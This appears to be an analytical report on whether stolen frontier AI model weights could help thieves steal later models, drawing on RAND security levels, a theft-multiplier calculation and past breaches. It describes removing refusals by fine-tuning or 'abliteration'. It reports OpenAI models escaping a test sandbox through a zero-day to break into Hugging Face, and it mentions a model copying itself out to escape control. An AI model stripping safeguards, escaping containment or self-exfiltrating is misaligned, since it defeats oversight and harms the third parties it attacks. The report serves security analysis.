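# Stolen Frontier AI Models as Tools for Further Theft from Their Developers

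## What does a thief of frontier model weights get?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. To answer a user's request, a program does arithmetic on these numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file can do the same arithmetic on other machines. Labs that depend on selling access to a model therefore usually keep its weights private.

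Much of the writing on weight theft concerns commercial loss and national rivalry. As models have become better at hacking, a narrower worry has grown that one theft makes another more likely. A thief could use a stolen model that can find software flaws and break into networks to carry out further break-ins. The lab that trained it is an obvious next target, because its next model will be better. Whether the first theft does raise the chance of a second depends first on what the thief can do with the weights.

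### Running a model without its developer

A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed layout of calculations, and billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of text and practice until the outputs are good, after which the weights stay fixed. To answer a request, a program splits the text into tokens (fragments of words, about four for every three words) and passes them through the architecture's layers, multiplying by the weights at each layer, to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, without needing the lab at any step.

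Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so ten million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, cost at most $50. The report names only two other things a thief with the weights needs: computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

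To use a stolen model for hacking, a thief needs hardware and software that can run it. Labs do not publish the number of weights in their closed models, but a model with a trillion weights would take up a terabyte at one byte per weight. The graphics processors that run the model normally hold all of it in their own memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1.1 terabytes of this memory, so one server is barely enough, and a bigger model would need several. The thief also needs serving software to split the model across processors and schedule the work. Free programs such as vLLM do this for published models, but a closed model with an unusual architecture would require some engineering first.

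Then there is working memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, to avoid computing them again, and hacking tasks are long. An agent, meaning a model in a loop with tools such as a command line, may read the output of hundreds of commands before it gets anywhere. Meta's published Llama 3.1 70B model gives a sense of scale. Each of its 80 layers keeps two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token, at two bytes a number:

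2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A task of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 33 gigabytes. Twenty agents working in parallel would need about 655 gigabytes, several times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs shrink this store considerably, but a criminal with one rented server will still run far fewer agents than a state with a data centre, and so get less hacking per day from the same weights.

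### A hosted model and a stolen copy

Most users of a closed model reach it through a chat window or a programming interface, and their requests run on machines that the lab controls. The lab can read those requests, filter them and close accounts. Anthropic did so with users who had misused its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Such controls can also stop legitimate users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. When Hugging Face investigated, CBS News reported, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack. Hugging Face instead used open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download.

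A stolen copy comes without the filters, monitoring and account system, which are separate software on the lab's servers, and the thief has no reason to rebuild them. The copy does keep the model's trained tendency to refuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves. But whoever holds the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, here ones where the model complies with requests it used to refuse. Another method, "abliteration", compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusal and edits the weights to suppress it.

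The evidence that safety training can be removed comes from open-weight models, on which anyone can try it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites many studies in which researchers did this, and concludes that stolen closed weights would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations. The same method should work on stolen models, since it requires only a copy of the weights.

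One defence that survives theft better is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the skill. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. For hacking, that loss looks too great to accept, because finding a flaw in a program and repairing it draw on much the same knowledge, and labs sell their models largely for programming.

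A thief may not have to remove a model's refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on how labs protect the models they use in-house, describes "helpful-only" versions, which lack model-level safeguards and which labs commonly keep for staff and for safety tests. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced refusals on hacking for a safety test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. An intruder who reaches a store of weights could well find a helpful-only copy next to the public version, and nobody could recall that copy once it was stolen.

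### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways an attacker might get at weights, from bribing staff to exploiting a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it). In every case, the thief must also move the data out of the victim's systems, a step called exfiltration, which the size of the file makes harder. RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed to withstand the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on research secrets, kept the definitions of the attackers unchanged.

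| Class | Typical operations | People | Time | Budget up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | 1, some expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 professionals | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | 100, varied skills | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
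| OC5 | Top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The operation classes differ in more than budget. An OC4 operation also has state infrastructure and legal cover, and an insider counts as OC3 because of their access, despite having far less money and skill than a syndicate. The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several rows. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. The security levels do not guarantee protection. A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart "most" operations of its class, and RAND calls the equivalent claim for SL5 only plausible.

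No public audit shows which security level the frontier labs have reached, and outside estimates differ by about one level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3 and adds that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, such as letting only pre-approved programs run. In April 2025, Dean's *Security Forecast* placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and Google perhaps at SL3, because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily work. Security has probably improved since then. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and reports Google DeepMind's own statement that it has implemented SL2. It also notes that Anthropic's standard leaves out insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. This exclusion also matters for outside attacks, because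 a hacker who takes over such an employee's account gains the same access.

SL3 is therefore best taken as the optimistic end of the range. The labs' own documents do little to narrow that range, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. None of the estimates puts a lab at SL4. If they are right, an ordinary, well-run operation by a capable state has a fair chance of success even without using a stolen model.

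### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt to access their weights. Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on the letters, that few cases of such theft are known. "Few" allows for some cases, but no named theft from a frontier lab appears to have become public since December 2025.

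RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases outsiders already had copies with the developer's consent, so these leaks are poor evidence of how hard it is to break into a lab.

The absence of a publicly reported theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the lab might not know about the theft.

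Press coverage often confuses weight theft with two other things, one of which is unauthorised access to a lab's systems or models. In April 2026, a group of outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was then on limited release. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes both as serious lapses, and neither account mentions stolen weights. The Hugging Face breach, in which ITPro reported that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and zero-days to get test solutions, was also a case of unauthorised access. Such incidents show that defences fail, but they don't give anyone a copy of a model to run on their own hardware.

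The other is distillation, which Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, describe as training a student model on a parent model's outputs. The student gains some of the parent's abilities, but the parent's weights never leave the lab. American labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing this on a large scale, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on distillation and similar extraction. China rejects claims of unfair practice. RAND's list of 38 routes includes distillation because its study also covered mimicry of a model. The question of repeat theft requires separating distillation from weight theft, because a distilled model may lack the hacking skills that would make a stolen one dangerous.

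### Why steal weights at all?

Hacking is one of several motives for stealing model weights, and some of the others are weaker than they look. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could profit from selling public access, because the lab's scale lets it offer prices that few could match. He also thinks the weights reveal little about how the lab made the model beyond its architecture. Selling the weights to another government might bring $100 million or more, though perhaps much less if free open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. Hacktivists might publish a model on principle. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy itself out to escape control.

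Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that the lab has not yet released, if it speeds up AI research and so lets a lagging country catch up. He also lists misuse with the safeguards removed, such as mass surveillance and weapons development, and hacking is another misuse of this kind. He mentions the link between hacking and further theft only in a footnote, which imagines AI giving weak attackers enough help to steal from a lab. He thinks this is very unlikely, and says that even if it were plausible he would worry more about states. But his doubt concerns newcomers with few resources, and a state that already has one lab's model is in a different position.

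## How could one theft make the next one easier?

A theft compounds when it raises the chance of later thefts from the same developer. Most directly, the thief could use the stolen model to break into the lab or one of its suppliers (the outside firms and projects whose software, hosting or staff the lab relies on), steal the weights of the next model, and then use that better model to do the same again.

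Put as an argument, this has five premises:

1. The stolen model is better at hacking than the thief's other tools.
2. The thief can run it at scale.
3. The lab or its suppliers have flaws that the model can find.
4. Access gained through those flaws can end in another theft of weights.
5. The advantage lasts until the next generation, meaning the lab's next major model, exists.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, a premise can be partly true, which reduces how much the first theft helps with the next but doesn't eliminate the help.

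### What the stolen model has to offer

A stolen model's skills matter only if they give the attacker uplift, which is what the attacker can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. A thief who could do just as well with a free model has gained none. In March 2026, Anthropic's Mythos appeared to have a wide lead over other models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an unpublished Anthropic blog post that called it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". But Anthropic was describing its own product, and Fortune (2026) soon reported research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that freely downloadable models could have detected several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. AISLE's test was easier, however, because its researchers started with prior knowledge and did not simply point a model at a whole codebase.

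Free models have also improved. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes the Chinese company Moonshot AI's plan to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. If a stolen model is no better at hacking than the best free one, the theft may still do the lab great harm, but it doesn't make the next theft more likely.

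The thief also has to run many copies of the model on their own machines. This takes hardware, serving software and a harness, the software that gives the model tools it can use. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a newsletter article about the prospect of a free model as strong as Mythos, counts the harness as a separate requirement. Stealing the weights does not provide it. A lab can tailor its harness and model to each other, so a thief who has only the weights will probably get less out of them at first than the lab's own testers did.

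The number of hacking attempts matters because most fail. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65 in early 2026, and that no public model completed the attack. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost £65,000, well under the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

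Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places and each failure on a live network gives the defender another chance to notice. The same agency found the attacks of current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. But a thief can search a supplier's published code for flaws offline, undetected and as often as the hardware allows. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI lists among its lessons that attackers may adopt autonomous collectives of offensive agents. A thief who can run only a few copies has a good assistant for the team's human hackers, which raises the chance of a second theft only a little.

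### What the lab has to leave open

The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes in an essay on AI security that a leading lab's codebases can run to billions of lines. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 study of weight theft, said in a podcast interview that machine learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure", more so than other software (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). He said that firms rarely audit the firmware of graphics processors, and that the programs that manage training runs depend on an enormous amount of other code. Some of these programs come with documentation that warns against using them in a secure environment.

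Labs may have improved their security since 2024, but OpenAI's models still found a flaw to exploit in July 2026. Before breaking into Hugging Face, the models had to escape their test environment, and ITPro reported that they did so through a zero-day in the third-party software that the environment used to install packages. Compromising a supplier can also give attackers access to many of its customers at once. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, when a group thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software firm's updates. The update reached 18,000 organisations, and the group chose more than 200 of them to exploit.

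A lab can search the same code with its own model, which will usually be newer. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that malicious holders of stolen weights escape the reputational, legal and commercial constraints on a legitimate developer. A thief can therefore probe a supplier's live systems, which a lab cannot do without permission. If the defenders have still found and fixed every flaw the stolen model can find, the model gives the thief no flaws to exploit.

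A stolen model could also help attackers with phishing and impersonation, which don't depend on flaws in code. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable of some fifty experts, summarised in its *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Several participants expected AI to help defenders find and patch software flaws quickly, which would make phishing and impersonation more attractive to attackers by comparison.

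An attacker can break into a lab without getting the weights, as the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages shows. One obstacle is the size of the file, which Dean forecast at 8 terabytes for a frontier model at the end of 2026. A lab that restricts outgoing traffic can make moving that much data slow and conspicuous. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker could compress the weights 16 to 100 times, which would shrink Dean's 8 terabytes to between 80 and 500 gigabytes.

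A thief who can get the weights through an employee has little need for a hacking model. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a lab that gives fifty employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that at least one leaks them is almost two-thirds, since the chance that none does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A hacking model is also of limited help if the lab keeps its weights on machines with no outside connection. If a thief's access doesn't lead to the weights, the lab suffers more break-ins and may lose research secrets, but the thief doesn't get a better model to use in the next theft.

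Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation surpasses them, and Nevo said that depends on the use. Being surpassed matters in a strategic competition between countries, he said, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worried more about someone abusing a model "to do something terrible", and for that he did not care whether the lab had something more capable a few months later.

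Theft from a lab resembles both cases. An unpatched flaw is as open to an old model as to a new one, as in Nevo's case of abuse. But the lab keeps improving its defences, partly with newer models, so the thief's advantage can shrink even though the stolen model is no less capable. A typical operation by a state-sponsored group, as RAND describes it, takes a year. If a lab produced a new generation of models every six months, a thief who began planning the next break-in on the day of the first theft would finish it after the lab had produced two more generations. If the thief's advantage had gone by then, the first theft would not have helped with the second, even if the other four premises were true at the start.

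### Who has made the argument

No published work appears to set out all five steps. Several state one or two of them, and the full argument has to be put together from these.

Banerjee's footnote about weak attackers comes close to the idea that one theft could make the next easier. It makes their success depend on hacking becoming far easier than defence, but it doesn't say where their AI comes from, so it doesn't link one theft to the next. IFP likewise warns that AI models, stolen or not, will increasingly empower "less-resourced adversaries". It adds that attackers are likely to benefit first because they can use a new tool at once against existing flaws, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate before they put it into critical systems.

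Numerous participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that a stolen model could give states and others a meaningful uplift in dangerous capabilities, even where a competitor seems close behind. In a paper for the same event, Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute wrote that a hostile nation could build a stolen model into its espionage, and that criminals could fine-tune one for cybercrime. He also reported fears at the US National Security Agency of a "swarm" of state espionage against American AI companies, but he did not say that spies could use a stolen model against those companies. In Dean's scenario, China steals a model in early 2027 and the two sides then attack each other's AI projects, but the aim is sabotage rather than further theft, and China's models are still weaker at hacking.

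It would be wrong to infer much from the gap, because until recently no model was good enough at hacking for the question to arise. People who think that states can already steal from a lab, as Banerjee does, also have little reason to ask whether a stolen model would help those states do it again.

### Four possible outcomes

If a first theft does affect later ones, it could do so in several ways, some much more harmful than others.

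The first theft might make only one more theft easier. Suppose the thief uses the stolen model to search the code of the lab's suppliers and finds twenty previously unknown flaws. It uses them to steal the lab's next model, the lab investigates, and the suppliers fix all twenty. A second search of the same code may find few new flaws, even with the newly stolen model, because the defenders will have searched it too by then.

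A stolen model is unlikely to keep helping a thief steal later generations, because it falls behind them. Other gains from the break-in could last longer, such as hidden access to a supplier's network or knowledge of how the lab arranges its systems. Nevo put the SolarWinds attackers' undetected access at about 14 months, which might span two or three generations of models. A thief could have these other gains without ever running the stolen model.

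In the opening story, each stolen model helps only with the next theft, but that theft brings a new model, and the process continues until an attempt fails. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a small real analogue, an attack tool that looks for AI models whose owners have left them open to the internet. The tool directs the model to scan for new targets and steal databases and credentials, for up to 100,000 steps without human input. The secrets it looks for include access keys to paid AI services, which attackers can use to run further attacks.

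The security firm Symantec learned this when the operators sent their complete instructions to a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The instructions show how the operators designed the tool, but not how often it succeeds. The operators also hijacked access to models rather than stealing weights, and they looked for any weak target, which is much easier than stealing again from one well-defended lab.

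Finally, one theft could make the next less likely to succeed, because a lab that discovers it may tighten its security. Banerjee says that attackers might get only "one chance", though he would not be surprised if they got many. But the lab has to notice the theft first, and participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed to long detection times and limited internal visibility at AI companies.

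### Putting numbers on the effect

All four outcomes correspond to values of one number, the theft multiplier k, which is the factor by which an earlier theft changes the chance that someone steals a later generation of the model. If k is 1, the earlier theft makes no difference. If k is above 1, thefts compound, and if it is below 1, the lab has become safer.

A simple model shows how much k matters, using inputs that are illustrative, not estimates. A lab builds four generations, each with a 10% chance of being stolen. Once a thief has taken any generation, the chance for each later one is k times 10%. The model's output is the average number of thefts the lab prevents in total by preventing the theft of the first generation.

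Take a lasting k of 2. If the thief gets the first generation, each of the other three has a 20% chance of theft, and the expected total is

1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6

If the lab prevents that theft, the second generation has the ordinary 10% chance. The third has a 10% chance if the second stayed safe and a 20% chance if it did not:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11

For the fourth, the chance that the second and third both stayed safe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its own chance of theft is

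0.81 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.119

These add up to 0.1 + 0.11 + 0.119 = 0.329 expected thefts, which is about 1.27 fewer than 1.6. By preventing one theft, the lab also prevents, on average, about a quarter of another.

| Effect of an earlier theft | Expected thefts if the first generation is stolen | Expected thefts if it is not | Thefts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
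| One-off gain: k = 5 for one generation, after the first theft only | 1.70 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| Renewed gain: k = 5 for one generation after each theft | 2.02 | 0.40 | 1.62 |
| Lasting gain, k = 2 | 1.60 | 0.33 | 1.27 |
| Lasting gain, k = 5 | 2.50 | 0.42 | 2.08 |
| Reversal, lasting k = 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

How long the gain lasts matters about as much as its size. A fivefold gain that works once is worth little more to the thief than a lasting twofold one. Where the effect is lasting, the results follow a short formula:

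thefts prevented = 1 + 0.271 × (k − 1)

The 0.271 comes from 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81). Each term in brackets is the chance that no other theft has set off the multiplier before that generation arrives. The lab gains less from preventing the first theft if another would have set off the multiplier anyway.

The result also depends on the starting risk. If the chance of theft per generation is 50% instead of 10%, a lasting k of 2 gives 1.88 thefts prevented. But k can't exceed 2 in that case, because doubling 50% already gives 100%. At 10%, k can be as high as 10. So if a lab's security is already poor, even a very capable stolen tool can't multiply the risk by much.

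The model counts all thefts as equally harmful, which is probably its least realistic feature. Later generations are more capable, so stealing them should usually do more damage. If the harm doubles with each generation, preventing the first theft at a lasting k of 2 averts 2.21 times the harm of that theft, compared with 1.27 times when all thefts count equally. At a k of 0.5, the same weighting lowers the figure from 0.86 to 0.40, because the hardening that followed the first theft would have protected the more dangerous models. Weighting by harm therefore makes it more important to know whether k is above or below 1.

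It would be hard to measure k by watching what happens to labs, because repeat thefts could be common even if k were exactly 1. For example, if half of all labs had an 18% chance of theft per generation and the other half had a 2% chance, the average would be 10%, and nine out of ten first thefts would hit the weaker labs. Even if thefts had no effect on one another, a lab that had lost one generation would have a 16.4% chance of losing the next. That is 1.6 times the average, only because labs that have already had a theft are more likely to have bad security.

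### Different thieves

The 10% in the model is the combined risk from all possible thieves, and a stolen AI model would not help them equally. Suppose five groups each have about a 2% chance of stealing the lab's AI model in a given generation. One succeeds, keeps the stolen model to itself and becomes five times as likely to succeed again. Its own chance rises to 10%, but the lab's overall risk rises only from roughly 10% to 18%, a k of about 1.8.

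A leading state is best placed to run the stolen model because it has its own data centres and the staff to build a harness, but it also already has the best hacking tools. Nevo mentions Chinese rules that require researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. He adds that a capable attacker can get a steady supply of flaws by breaking into the channels others use to report them. For a state with a stock of zero-days, the stolen model mostly saves labour, and it can't raise the chance of a successful theft much if that chance was already high.

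By contrast, a stolen model could be far more capable than the members of a weaker group, but they would have fewer machines to run it on and less experience of getting a large file out of a guarded network. A weak group could not break into a frontier lab, so it would more likely get the weights through an insider, a purchase or a leak. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable worried about stolen models spreading to groups that could never train a frontier model but could weaponise one.

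If someone published the weights, everyone would have them at once. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could redistribute an unrestricted copy at scale. In the five-group example, every group's chance would rise to 10% and the lab's overall risk to about 41%, a k of a little over 4, even before counting newcomers. That figure leaves out defenders, such as suppliers that had no access to the model and could now use it to check their own code. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies made a similar case for published models in a July 2026 letter, arguing that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Attackers would probably still have a head start, given IFP's point about slow adoption.

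The lab would also learn of the theft if the thief published the model. Banerjee suggests that a lab could train its model to give a recognisable response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model. The lab can't run this test on a copy that a state keeps secret. Such a state gains less from the model than a weaker group would, but it is also the thief least likely to prompt the security improvements that would push k below 1.

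## Have stolen tools and secrets been used against their owners before?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, so there are no repeat thefts to study. But thieves have stolen other things that help with hacking, and the aftermath of several of those thefts is well documented. Intruders have used stolen secrets, such as passwords, keys and source code, to get further into the company that lost them. Stolen hacking tools have caused far more damage overall, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used one to break into its original owner. A stolen model resembles the tools more than the secrets, which counts against the idea that stealing a model helps thieves steal more from its developer, though less than it first appears to.

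### Stolen secrets

In March 2011, intruders stole data from the American security firm RSA about its login product, SecurID. A SecurID token is a small device that shows a new code every minute or so, which the user types in along with a password. The token and the employer's server both calculate the code from the same secret number, so anyone who learns that number can calculate the code too. RSA caught the attack in progress and told its customers on 17 March. It was confident that the stolen data did not enable "a successful direct attack" on them, but said the data could be used to weaken the product as part of a broader attack. RSA did not specify what the intruders had taken.

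About two months later, intruders attacked the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, whose 126,000 employees used the tokens to log in from outside, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lockheed Martin Cyber Attack*. On 2 June, RSA confirmed that the attackers had used its stolen data, in a letter quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Lockheed said it had stopped the attack, but security experts were sceptical, according to SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach*. In October, RSA still knew of no other use of the data, according to Coviello's *Written Testimony* (2011) to a House committee. By then RSA had offered customers new tokens with new secret numbers, which made the stolen data useless against anyone who accepted them.

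The thieves used the data stolen from RSA to target Lockheed, a customer that relied on RSA's product to keep intruders out. They are not known to have used it to get back into RSA itself. An AI lab is a customer of many such firms, so data stolen from one of them could be used against the lab even if nothing had been stolen from the lab itself.

LastPass, which stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults, suffered two thefts. In August 2022 an intruder got into a developer's laptop and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 source code repositories, which contained an encrypted key to its backup database. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), LastPass believed the key was still safe because the means of decrypting it was stored separately, in the work vaults of four senior engineers.

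On 12 August, one day after LastPass's first alert, an intruder compromised the home computer of one of those four engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program. The intruder recorded the engineer's keystrokes and got a master password that opened both a personal and a work vault. Between 16 and 18 August, LastPass changed the access keys to its cloud storage, which should have shut the intruder out. But on 20 August the intruder exported the contents of the work vault, which presumably included the new keys. Those contents and the encrypted key from the first theft were enough to copy the backup database.

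The copying continued until 22 September. A week before it ended, Toubba, LastPass's chief executive, told customers in an update to his *Notice of Security Incident* (2022) that the investigation was complete and had found no intruder activity beyond four days in August. Amazon's monitoring system raised an alert in October, but LastPass's security team did not hear of it for 18 days because of confusion over who should handle it. LastPass had known about the first theft almost at once but misjudged how useful the stolen material was. Toubba's *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (2023) acknowledged that the company had closed the first incident before it learned that an intruder had used what was taken in it to choose targets for the second.

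This is the clearest precedent for one theft enabling another from the same owner, since the intruder could not have read the backups without the key from the first theft. However, the ICO said it had no evidence tying both incidents to a single person or group.

The backups included customers' encrypted vaults, and anyone who holds a copy can keep guessing master passwords offline indefinitely, even if LastPass changes its own keys. TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have linked a string of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach, although the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had decrypted vault data.

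In late November 2023, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds hack, known to Microsoft as Midnight Blizzard, guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account. It used the account to reach the company's corporate email, where it read messages to and from senior executives and security staff. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the break-in a week later. On 8 March it reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some emails contained login details that customers had sent to Microsoft. In April the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to find and reset any of their own login details that might be in the stolen emails.

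Microsoft had known about the theft for weeks, and the group still got further in. Resetting a stolen password is quick, but someone first has to read the stolen mail to find out which passwords it contains.

The same group had also looked at Microsoft source code during the SolarWinds campaign in 2020. The 2023 break-in had no obvious connection to that earlier theft, since it began with a guessed password.

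### Stolen hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had taken from the "Equation Group", security researchers' name for hackers linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some of the files dated from 2013, but the network equipment maker Cisco found that one of them exploited a flaw in its firewalls that it had not known about.

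The most damaging of the tools was EternalBlue, which the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. It is a program that exploits a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had warned the company after learning of the possible theft. But many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, when criminals released WannaCry, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands a ransom. WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

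A Chinese espionage group had some of the same tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The security firm Symantec reported in May 2019 that this group, which it calls Buckeye, had used a variant of an Equation Group backdoor since March 2016, against targets in Hong Kong, Belgium and elsewhere. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic of an American attack, and that it most likely had not broken into anything to get them. The exploit that delivered the backdoor relied on two Windows flaws, and Microsoft did not patch the second until March 2019, three years after Buckeye's first known use.

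Buckeye does not appear to have used the tools against the United States. Symantec's researchers suggested two reasons to the New York Times: the Americans might have defences against their own weapons, and an attack would have revealed that China had the tools. Both reasons would apply to a state that had stolen an AI model, because the lab knows its own model better than anyone and using the model against the lab would risk revealing the theft.

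In 2020, the group behind the SolarWinds hack stole testing tools from FireEye, a security firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December and published more than 300 countermeasures the same day, mostly rules that help security software recognise the tools. It could write them quickly because it still had its own copies of the tools. None of the tools contained a zero-day, and FireEye had seen no sign of anyone using them. Within a week, its investigation had also uncovered the tampered SolarWinds updates, which exposed the group's hidden access to many other organisations.

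### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed little. Its spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through the environment of one of its outside vendors (Jungco, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026). It also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment (The Next Web, 2026). It did not name the vendor.

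The rest comes from press reports, which rely mostly on one anonymous person. That person gave Bloomberg documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, so the basic claim of access is fairly credible. The explanation of how the group got in is harder to check. The group reportedly guessed the model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models, which a breach at Mercor, a firm that supplies training data and evaluations to AI labs, had exposed. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, free software for connecting programs to AI models, which another group of hackers had compromised first.

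The group learned where to look from the stolen details, but it seems to have got in through a contractor's permission to use Anthropic's models. The longer extracts from Bloomberg's article in Slashdot's post of the same title describe the source as having gained this permission through contract work evaluating the models. Tom's Hardware therefore puts too much weight on Mercor when it concludes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that outsiders exploited shared accounts and access keys at vendors, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

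Nobody reported that the group had copied any weights. It used the model on Anthropic's servers, and the source said the group stuck to simple jobs such as building websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the security officer David Lindner said that if a random online forum could get access, China must already have done so, but this is a guess, and nobody has produced evidence for it.

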